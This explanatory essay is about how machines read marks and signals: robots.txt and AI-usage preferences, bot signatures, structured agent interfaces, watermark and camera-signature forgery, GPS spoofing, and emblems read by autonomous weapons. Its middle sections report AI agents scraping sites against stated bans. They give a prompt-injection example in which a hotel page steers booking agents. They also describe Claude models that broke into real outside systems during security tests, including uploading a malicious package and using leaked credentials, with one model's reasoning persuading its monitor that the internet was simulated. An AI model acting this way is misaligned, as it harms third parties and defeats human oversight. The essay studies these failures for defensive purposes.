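Many website owners now care more about how a page is used than about who fetches it. A newspaper may want search engines to list its articles but not want AI companies to train on them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has devised a line for robots.txt that lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the company announced that it would add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

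The IETF is trying to agree on a common vocabulary for AI usage preferences. By March, its group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, and the group's chair complained of little progress between meetings. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) was updated in August but is still a draft. A companion draft on how to attach the preferences to a page had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, although the group's target for both was August 2026.

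Other signals describe a site instead of restricting it. A shop can use schema.org, a shared vocabulary, to label one number as a price and another as a model number. The llms.txt file, proposed in 2024, is a short guide to a site for language models. *terms.txt* (2026) calls such files "declarations with nothing behind them".

A site can also offer agents a structured interface instead of a screen. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, a shop can publish functions such as "search" and "add to cart", each with a written description and a list of inputs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted about 4,888 MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period studied, so an agent that misreads a signal is now more likely to take a wrong action than just to report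 wrong information.

Bot identity signals are sent by the visitor to the website. A crawler normally gives its name in a line of text that anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that bots sign their requests instead. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address and includes their location in each request. By September this had become a working-group draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the sender will behave well. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, want websites to be able to admit welcome bots without tying each request to a particular sender.

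At present, a bot that identifies itself can be refused access that an unidentified one gets. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites, neither program could read the home page. Three of the four large merchants they studied closely also refused the programs at their offer pages. An AI assistant that worked in a person's ordinary browser and didn't announce itself got into all three. Four merchants is a tiny sample, and the study comes from a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants, but the result shows why a developer might prefer an agent that doesn't identify itself.

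The law doesn't yet settle whether an agent must identify itself. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI search company whose shopping agent operated inside customers' accounts without announcing that it was an AI. An American appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

### Whether crawlers and agents obey

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their university's sites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The stricter the rules, the less the bots obeyed them, and crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file at all. But *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another that attributed some of the violations to spoofing. Site operators can't always tell from their logs whether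 a request came from a disobedient crawler or an impostor using its name. Signed requests would help them distinguish the two.

Agents that act for a user are a newer kind of website visitor. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by asking them to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping in their robots.txt, terms of service or both. Given only that request, five of the agents complied with almost none of the prohibitions, and Grok 4.2 complied with 11%. The test was strict because it counted fetching a single page as a violation, and some users would call that browsing.

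Looking up the rules made little difference. When the prompt included links to a site's robots.txt and terms, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms on 82.8% of the sites with a ban, but stayed off only 14.2% of those sites. The agents gave reasons for 535 of the violations that Imperial and colleagues examined. In almost 70% of these, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms.

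That is a bad way to use robots.txt, because only 602 of the 1,626 sites with a ban (37%) stated it there. The rest stated it only in the prose of their terms, which the agents were able to read. Having a machine-readable file to check seems to have made the agents less likely to use their own judgement.

An agent that refuses every request would comply with every ban, so Imperial and colleagues also counted refusals on the 269 sites without a ban. They gave a similar task to 180 people, who decided whether to press a button to scrape each site.

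| Reader and instruction | Refused where scraping was banned | Refused where it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to comply with the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, given the text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to comply with the rules | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% |
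| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| People, given the rules and a legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% |

The gap between the two columns measures how much the reader responded to the site's rules. When shown the text, Claude had a gap of 75 percentage points, compared with 10 for people who got the plain request. The gap almost disappeared when the user told Claude to ignore the rules, so Claude was responding to the wording of the request rather than to the site.

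### Whether structured interfaces help

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and gave agents the same 91 tasks through different interfaces. One agent clicked through ordinary pages. Another searched an index of text that a search engine had extracted from those pages. A third called the shops' MCP functions, and a fourth used NLWeb, in which a shop answers plain-language questions with schema.org data. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over four models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses correct products or adds wrong ones.

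| Interface | F1, specific searches | F1, vague searches | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 0.77 | 0.63 | 241,000 | 291 s |
| Index of the pages | 0.91 | 0.61 | 47,000 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.90 | 0.59 | 140,000 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.92 | 0.66 | 71,000 | 53 s |

The savings in time and tokens are large, but shops may not need to build special interfaces for search to get them. The index agent used text written for people and did about as well as the agents with structured data. Some of the gain probably came from better search, since all three faster agents searched by meaning while the first agent had to use each shop's own search box. Structure looks more useful for actions such as filling a cart and checking out, where the score rose from 0.77 with ordinary pages to 0.92 with MCP.

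A structured interface also may not cover everything an agent needs to do. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.65% of tasks by using the screen, 53.23% with MCP tools alone and 75.12% with both. Nearly half of the failures with tools alone happened because no tool covered what the task required. An agent should therefore keep the ability to read the screen.

A structured interface isn't always easier for a model to use, either. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) offered agents the same actions through MCP or through typed commands. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In a simulated shop, it did better with MCP, scoring 64.4 compared with 59.5 with commands.

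Written guidance for agents has mixed results too. In *WebRetriever* (2026), operating manuals for unfamiliar websites raised average success from 21.1% to 29.2%. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that about one in four popular, active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub has an instruction file for coding agents. But *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that such files don't significantly improve task success and raise the cost of running the model by over 20%. A likely reason is that a coding agent can learn most of what it needs from the code. The file is more useful for information that isn't in the code, such as whether contributors must disclose that they used AI.

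No interface can supply facts that a site's owner hasn't published. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that an agent could establish the full price, including tax, at only 18 of 330 online stores. Their automated check tended to be too harsh, so the true number may be higher. When the full price is missing, an agent with a fixed budget can read the page perfectly and still not know whether it is allowed to buy.

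### When a description becomes a command

A wrong barcode can make a till charge for the wrong product, but it can't give the till a different job, because the till treats the code only as a product number. A language model accepts any text. It receives the user's request, the developer's instructions, a shop's page and the description of an MCP tool as one sequence of tokens, in which orders and statements of fact have the same form. If a hotel's page includes a line telling booking agents to choose the most expensive room, an agent might obey that line instead of treating it only as information. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

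An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because many legitimate signals are instructions. Site owners use robots.txt files to tell crawlers to keep out, and developers use instruction files to tell coding agents which tests to run. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to decide. A hotel may exclude agents from its website, but it has no right to decide how they spend their users' money.

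The common reply is to label text by its source. The software that assembles the model's input adds markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user or an outside source such as a web page. Developers then train the model to give text from the developer and the user more authority than text from outside sources. The markers can reliably identify the source if the software prevents web pages from imitating them, since a page's author doesn't control what the software adds later. The model is the weaker part, because it has only learned to favour some sources and may not do so every time, whereas a program that verifies a signature applies a fixed rule.

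The scraping test gives some idea of how much position matters. GPT-5.2 complied with 14.2% of the bans when it had links to the rules and 73.9% when the user's message contained their text. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 16.6% and 75.2%. Qwen3 Max complied with under 8% either way. Some of the difference may come from agents that never opened the linked terms. Nobody in the test was trying to mislead the agents, so these figures don't measure how well source labels resist an attack.

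Trusting the user's message is also risky. When the prompt contained the rules and a legal warning, the share of sites where Claude checked the live robots.txt fell from 100% to 1.6%. Imperial and colleagues warn that somebody could paste false terms into the prompt. Limiting what the agent can do is a firmer safeguard. For example, a booking agent with a payment card capped at £200 can't buy a £900 suite, whatever it reads.

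### When the label is false and the surroundings are real

A label from a trusted source can also be wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August. In a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so it doesn't belong with these four (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

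In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the output probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

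The model seems to have given a false statement about its surroundings more weight than evidence it could read perfectly well, though misplaced trust may not fully explain what it did. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, doubt should have made it go ahead less often. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that it read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on with its task. That is the company's judgement of its own model, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is now investigating.

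The other incidents fit the pattern less well. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and broke into another organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed the outside machines were part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, so even a true statement about internet access would not have made those limits clear.

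When a label and its surroundings disagree, an agent should consider the consequences of each being wrong. The label "This is a simulation" permits actions that would otherwise be forbidden. If harming a real company is 99 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the agent should stop once the probability that the target is real exceeds 1%. In one replay, Mythos 5 put that probability at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less", which still isn't clearly below 1%.

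Counting clues won't always show whether a target is part of the exercise, because a good simulation would produce many of the same clues as a real system. The model doesn't have to decide this under the either-can-stop rule, because it would attack only when the label and the surroundings both indicated that the target was part of the exercise. It would therefore abandon some realistic exercises, which testers need. Testers could make this less common by listing the permitted systems and letting the model ask about anything else.

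Signals in an agent's environment can give it a reason to stop, but they shouldn't give it permission to continue, even if text on a web page says "this is only a test". Under this rule, a hostile page could halt an agent at any time, but that is usually much less harmful than letting the page direct the agent.

How and when the model receives a label matters too. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company 69% of the time, and a registration record showing that the company was years old barely changed that. A notice in the company's own system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a note in the user's turn cut it to zero. The note was both more forceful and from a more trusted source, so the test doesn't show how much each difference contributed. A trusted reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the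 model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Testers should therefore repeat such limits just before a risky action, and also block the action in software.

A second AI model is a weaker check if it learns about the situation from the first. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

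Letting a model end an impossible task without penalty also helps. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. When Anthropic gave the research model this permission, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

Newer models do better but still make the same kind of mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, but a model that is willing to do harm in a simulation could do real harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

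## Forged, moved and stripped marks

The statement that misled Claude in its security tests was an honest mistake. People also tamper with marks on purpose, in three ways. A *forged mark* comes from someone with no right to issue it. A *moved mark* is a genuine one attached to something it wasn't issued for. A *stripped mark* is one removed, covered or jammed so that the reader misses it. *Spoofing* means deceiving a reader with a forged or moved mark.

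Each attack breaks a different condition for relying on a mark, as the tags in the university basement show:

| Attack | Example | Condition it breaks | What a digital signature does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | A hoarder prints a green tag at home | The tag is genuine | Prevents it, as long as the key stays secret |
| Moving | He takes the tag off a microscope and ties it to a broken chair | The tag stays on its rightful bearer | Helps only if the signed statement describes the bearer and the reader can check the description |
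| Stripping | He turns a rival's tag to the wall | The robot can read the tag | Nothing, because the robot finds no signature to check |

Cryptography deals well with forging because no publicly known method lets anyone without the secret key compute a valid signature in a practical amount of time. It is harder to stop someone from moving a genuine mark to something it doesn't describe. A hash binds a provenance record to its file, but no hash can bind a mark to a physical object such as a microscope, or to the scene in front of a camera. A server's emblem has a similar weakness because it is tied only to an address. Digital marks are also easier to move than physical ones because copying leaves the original in place, so one genuine mark can appear in many places.

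### Road signs

A stop sign carries no signature, so anything that a car's software takes for a stop sign works as one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that fooled sign-reading software with printed stickers or posters. Some of the attacks hid real signs from the software, which has the same effect as stripping them, and others made it detect signs that weren't there. Nearly all the tests used academic software. Only two of the studies tested commercial cars, and each tested only one car model.

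Wang and colleagues tested four recent cars from popular brands against the three hiding attacks that had seemed most likely to work on unfamiliar software. They tried 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, three times each. The car read the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations, and the attack worked every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine, so the results may not hold at night or on a fast road.

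One likely reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have driven past it. When the testers showed them a sign for a few seconds and then removed it, the cars still remembered it a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment has a 35% chance of succeeding overall, while a fake sign with a 10% chance at each moment has a 65% chance.

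Later results for fake signs fit this reasoning. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertising logos or graffiti to people but that cars read as traffic signs. The pictures fooled the sign readers of two leading car brands in 97% of tests. In a simulation, the pictures made a self-driving system brake unnecessarily every time. The attacker needs a printed picture but doesn't need access to a real sign.

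These results mostly concern driver-assistance systems, where the driver can ignore a false reading. A robotaxi that compares signs with a detailed map might ignore it too, but neither study tested one.

### Watermarks

Anyone who has a watermarked picture also has the watermark, because the signal is in the pixels. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that someone can easily erase it by adding another watermark on top. To hide a signal, an encoder has to make changes that a decoder can detect but people won't notice, and an attacker needs almost the same kind of change to destroy it. The attack can choose the best overwriting strategy automatically, using a step that was between 87.8% and 95.3% accurate.

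Copying a watermark onto another picture has also become easier. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues did this with only one watermarked image and no knowledge of the system that marked it. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that works on both real photographs and AI images and is up to 50 times faster than earlier methods.

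This attack is closer to moving a mark than forging one, although researchers call it forgery, because the attacker reuses a genuine signal and never learns the key. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, explains why one family of watermarks is only weakly bound to a picture's content. These watermarks tie the signal to the random noise from which the image model starts, so an attacker can generate a completely different picture that inherits the watermark.

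Some cheats would want to add a "made by AI" mark. A politician caught on camera, for example, could have someone add one to the photograph and then dismiss it as fake. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls this a "reversal" attack, a term that also covers making synthetic media look authentic. A forger could also put a company's watermark on a vile image to make the company's model look responsible. *Reject and Report* (2026) points out that the company normally wouldn't know that someone was copying its watermark, and proposes a watermark that lets the company detect such copies.

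### The Nikon camera

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. By 4 September, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture taken with another camera, which had no certificate. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the signed picture passed the public verification tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes C2PA records.

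Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was genuine and nobody had stolen a key, but the signature was not bound to what the camera had photographed. One photographer carried out the attack with two camera bodies in less than a month.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports two gaps. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so an owner who never connected it could go on signing pictures. The checking tools could look for revoked certificates but didn't by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his fakes failed. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. In August 2026, a year after the launch, the service Nikon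 had suspended was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Sony tries to strengthen the binding at capture. Its cameras record depth information that helps show the subject was real and three-dimensional, not a picture on a screen. This check targets people who photograph screens, so it wouldn't necessarily stop someone who fed a file into the camera, as Horshack did. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists the signing licence at $24.99 a year and says that, as of December 2026, it covers still images only.

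### False positions at sea

A GPS receiver works out its position from timed signals that satellites broadcast. The civilian signals are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a stronger transmitter nearby can drown them out with false ones. A ship's navigation system then passes the false position to its AIS transponder, the radio that broadcasts the ship's position to other vessels, so the ship sends out a false mark without anyone on board intending to.

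In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for such false positions in AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They found 31 areas where many ships reported impossible movements at once, and strong evidence of GPS spoofing in 22 of them. Outside reports or earlier documented spoofing support the finding in 13 of the 22. In the other nine, the only evidence is the pattern of movement, such as nearly 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico that appeared to jump in the same directions at the same time.

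Some false positions are easy to recognise. Ships near Gaza appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, probably because air defences were trying to confuse drones. A smooth, straight track is more dangerous because a crew may believe it. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported position shifted onto a straight line. It was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. Raymaker and colleagues found ships displaced in January along the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, so crews could have been warned months earlier.

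GPS interference also happens outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 that affected ships approaching the Port of Long Beach.

Some ships also falsify their own positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, appeared to be on land near Vladivostok when it was probably visiting the port. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels did something similar, depending on how strict the test is. Turning the transponder off would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. As readers come to expect a mark, cheats have more reason to falsify it instead of stripping it.

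### Whether marks create a new weakness

Critics can argue that marks turn many small risks into one large one. Suppose ten makes of car read road signs with their own cameras, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of accepting a certain fake. Now suppose they all rely instead on marks signed with one key, which has a one-in-ten chance of leaking. The average number of makes fooled is one in both cases, but the chance that all ten are fooled together rises from one in ten billion to one in ten, because a leak affects every make.

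A reader that trusts marks may also stop checking anything else. Raymaker and colleagues say ships now depend so heavily on satellite navigation that crews have few practical alternatives when it fails. The web agents that found no ban in robots.txt and then ignored the site's written terms made a similar mistake.

Machine judgement has shared weaknesses too. Every car with the same software has the same blind spots, and Ma and colleagues' pictures fooled two brands without being tailored to either. Printing such a picture probably costs far less than stealing a well-guarded key, so a car that ignored signed marks and relied on its cameras would still be exposed to the cheaper attack.

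Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, compared four watermark detectors with five unaided detectors, which look for traces of AI generation in the picture itself. Three of the unaided detectors were academic, and two were commercial products that got only a small separate test. On undisturbed images, the watermark detectors were 99% to 100% accurate, while the best academic unaided detector averaged 96.5%, even though it had trained on pictures like the ones in the test. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, the academic unaided detectors' accuracy was 29% lower on average. The better commercial detector, HIVE, made no mistakes on 200 undisturbed images, but its accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers added noise, while the two watermark detectors in that test stayed at 100%. The best watermark detector took about 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 324 for the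 best academic unaided one.

The watermarks kept most of this lead when the researchers attacked both kinds of detector. Attackers who could query a watermark detector up to 10,000 times per image, but couldn't see its inner workings, almost never got it to accept an unmarked picture without visibly ruining the picture. When attackers had full access, every detector failed completely. The best watermark withstood changes about three times as large as the best academic unaided detector did in removal attacks, but less than twice as large in forgery attacks.

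The comparison supports using watermarks, but its forgery results are probably too favourable now. Guo and colleagues attacked the detectors with repeated small changes, but newer methods copy the signal from a genuinely watermarked image and need no queries. The benchmark also gives watermarks an advantage by assuming every AI image has one.

An attacker will choose the easiest attack that serves the purpose, so a marking scheme is only as strong as its resistance to that attack. This holds even though forging a signature can take more effort than fooling a camera. Breaking Nikon's signature would have been practically impossible, but one determined hobbyist moved it onto an AI picture. The critics are right about machines that act on a mark alone. If a machine checks the mark against its own judgement and can stop when the two disagree, a mark securely bound to what it describes usually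 makes the attacker's job harder.

### What the defences cost

**Revocation** lets an issuer cancel a mark after something goes wrong. It works only if somebody notices the problem, the issuer publishes the cancellation and readers check for it. The Nikon fakes got through because many readers didn't check. Checking online takes time and can reveal to the issuer which photograph a newspaper is examining. The newspaper could download the list of cancelled certificates instead, but its copy is out of date as soon as the issuer adds to the list.

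Revocation also harms honest users. Nikon told its early customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. If signatures have trusted time-stamps, an issuer can sometimes cancel only those made after a key leaked. That wouldn't have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw had been there from the start. Changing a watermark's key involves a similar choice. A detector that drops the old key can no longer recognise older images, but if it keeps the key, old copies of the watermark still work.

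**Short validity** limits the damage from an unnoticed key leak. A thief who gets a key at a random moment can use it for six months on average if certificates last a year, but only for 12 hours if they last a day. With one-day certificates, however, the camera has to connect every day. A photographer who spends three weeks without a connection would lose the ability to sign, and the issuer learns from each renewal that the camera is in use. Short validity also doesn't protect against a flaw like Nikon's, since a faulty camera can still renew its certificate.

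**Independent channels** force an attacker to deceive several systems at once. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* suggests finding positions from communications satellites and mobile-phone masts. Ships would need suitable receivers, and the masts are useful only near the coast. A ship's AIS track is not an independent check on its GPS, because the position in both comes from the same receiver. Radar does provide an independent check near land. If a ship has only two channels and they disagree, the crew knows that something is wrong but not which channel to believe.

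**Plausibility checks** look for marks that can't be true. Raymaker and colleagues flagged ships that appeared to exceed 60 knots, jump more than 5 km from their expected course or sail over land. In busy ports with no known spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one vessel in 1,000. It keeps false alarms this low by waiting until at least 70% of the positions in a half-hour window look wrong. In that time a ship travelling at 20 knots covers 10 nautical miles, and large ships need only one or two miles to stop or turn. A crew would therefore need a faster alarm and have to accept more false ones. An attacker who shifted the position slowly enough could probably avoid triggering either alarm.

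**Legal penalties** can deter people the authorities can identify and reach, such as a shop owner who copies a rival's labels. They are much less useful against an army spoofing GPS in a war, or soldiers misusing a protective emblem behind their own lines. Enforcement comes after the harm, and it works better when each mark can be traced to a person, which is a problem for a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. A badly drafted law could also punish people who find flaws. Horshack made a false credential and told the public about it, but he might have kept quiet if the law had banned forgery with no exception for testing.

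## What the absence of a mark means

A reader that looks for a mark and finds none can't tell whether somebody removed the mark or nobody ever issued one, but it still has to act. Many systems treat the lack of a mark as information, on the grounds that anything with a special status would have carried one.

### From no mark to no status

Suppose a weapon's software checks a van for a red cross and finds none. The argument that the van isn't an ambulance goes like this:

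1. The authorities have put an emblem on every ambulance.
2. Every one of those emblems is still in place and uncovered.
3. The software detects every uncovered emblem.
4. It has found no emblem on this van.
5. So the van isn't an ambulance.

The logic is valid, but the software has observed only the fourth step and must assume the first three. Small failure rates in those steps compound. If each step holds for 95% of the ambulances that passed the one before, the software finds an emblem on 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of ambulances and misses one in seven. The formula for untagged objects in the university basement shows how much such misses weaken the conclusion. The misses can also happen all at once, since a dust storm may hide every emblem in a district.

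Even if the van isn't an ambulance, it may be carrying a family. Step 5 would justify an attack only with the further premise that no one in war is protected without an emblem, and that premise is false.

### Closed and open defaults

A reader has a *closed default* if it treats anything unmarked as unprotected or untrusted. It has an *open default* if it treats unmarked things as unknown, so the reader or a person has to judge them on other evidence.

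A closed default is cautious when the mark grants permission, as a door pass does, because anyone without the mark is refused. When the mark protects its bearer, a closed default gives no protection to those who should have the mark but lack it. The web agents that found no ban in robots.txt and scraped the site were applying a closed default.

### Civilians need no emblem

The law of war defines civilians by what they are not. The ICRC's *Civilian person* describes a civilian in a war between states as anyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces or take part in a *levée en masse*, a population that takes up arms against an invader. Fighters have to distinguish themselves, usually with a uniform, but civilians don't have to register or wear a mark.

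Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Brehm (2019) concludes in *targeting people* that an attacker must presume such a person to be protected against direct attack. Evidence can overcome this presumption. The ICRC says attackers must assess whether the indications in the particular situation are sufficient to warrant an attack, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for himself, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is helping the enemy, and no mark shows which he is doing.

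Grimal and Pollard (2020) dispute the ICRC's guidance on civilians who join in the fighting and prefer to assess each case without presuming civilian status. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Lieber Institute) reports that states' practice is diverging, partly because war increasingly mixes civilians with military objectives. With or without the presumption, somebody has to assess the person, because a missing emblem doesn't establish their status.

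A weapon that stopped only for emblems would reverse the presumption even if nobody had decided to change the law. Suppose a street has 950 civilians, 10 medics who wear emblems and 40 fighters. Before the weapon checks anyone, the odds that a given person is protected are 960 to 40, or 24 to 1. If it finds no emblem on someone, the odds are still 950 to 40, or 23.75 to 1, yet it now treats that person as a target. Even if it recognised every emblem, 96% of the people it could attack would be civilians. Improving its emblem recognition from 90% to 100% would spare one more medic but no civilians.

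A real weapon would also compare people with a target profile, so the result would depend heavily on how well the profile separates fighters from everyone else. The ICRC doubts that any profile can do this reliably. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one raising it to shoot. Even a recognised signal can be ambiguous. Belgium and France are among the states that take a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States are among those that take it only as a wish to negotiate.

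Wounded and surrendering soldiers have no emblem either. The ICRC warns that using weapons that can't recognise them, especially in swarms, may break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors. Article 57 of the protocol also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when a machine selects the target. Verification means finding evidence that something is a lawful target, so failing to find an emblem can't be enough.

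### Tagging weapons instead of medics

The hospital emblem that Hinck and colleagues propose can't protect people on the move, so they also suggest marking handheld weapons. Each weapon would carry an active RFID tag, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. Manufacturers would have to fit tags that work on an internationally agreed frequency, and armies would have to add them to all their existing handheld weapons.

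This gets the default right. If the autonomous weapon failed to read a tenth of the tags in the street, it would spare four fighters and put no civilian at risk. If a tag's battery died, the weapon would spare an enemy soldier rather than kill a medic. But the tag is a much weaker idea than the default, as three cases show.

**A fighter removes the tag.** He could cut it off, wrap it in metal foil or use an old rifle that never had one. Almost every fighter would have an incentive to do this, because autonomous weapons would then leave him alone. Pretending to be a civilian in order to kill is already perfidy, and a treaty could also ban tampering, but someone would have to catch the offenders. If many fighters hid or removed their tags, their enemy would probably stop trusting the scheme and go back to cameras and target profiles. An autonomous weapon could treat a visible rifle without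 a tag as suspicious, but it would then have to judge whether the person holding it was a fighter or a farmer.

The law allows medics to carry pistols, but a tag on the pistol would make a medic look like a fighter. If all ten medics in the street carried tagged pistols, a fifth of the 50 tags would belong to protected people. If half the fighters then removed their tags, the share would rise to a third. Medics' pistols could have a special code, but fighters would want that code too, so the scheme would need issuers, signatures and checks like those for an emblem. Leaving the pistols untagged would give fighters a supply of untagged weapons to steal. Even an unarmed medic might be carrying a wounded soldier's rifle, and a tag's radio reply may not show which of three people standing together has the weapon.

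**An enemy uses the tags for tracking.** Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an army could locate opposing units by their tags, but they question whether this would make soldiers easier to find, since armies already have several ways to locate them. Their argument may hold for a tank column, but it is less convincing for a small patrol hiding in a wood. A tag with a fixed code would also let an enemy follow one rifle from barracks to the front. Changing the codes regularly would make this harder, but the signal would still reveal that somebody armed was nearby. Soldiers would have more reason to remove their tags if the tags made them easier to track. Hinck and colleagues also warn that the scheme could lead to constant surveillance of soldiers and civilians.

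A tag in the wrong place could be deadlier than a missing one. Somebody could hide a tagged pistol in a rival's car, or a retreating soldier could leave a tagged rifle in a family's house, so an autonomous weapon must not treat a tag as permission to attack. It could hold fire when it finds no tag, but then fighters without tags would be safe from it, and few armies would accept that.

### When only some headlines carry warnings

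People also draw conclusions from missing marks. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that warnings on some false headlines can make other headlines more believable. They began with a model of a reader who doesn't know whether fact-checkers have looked at a given headline.

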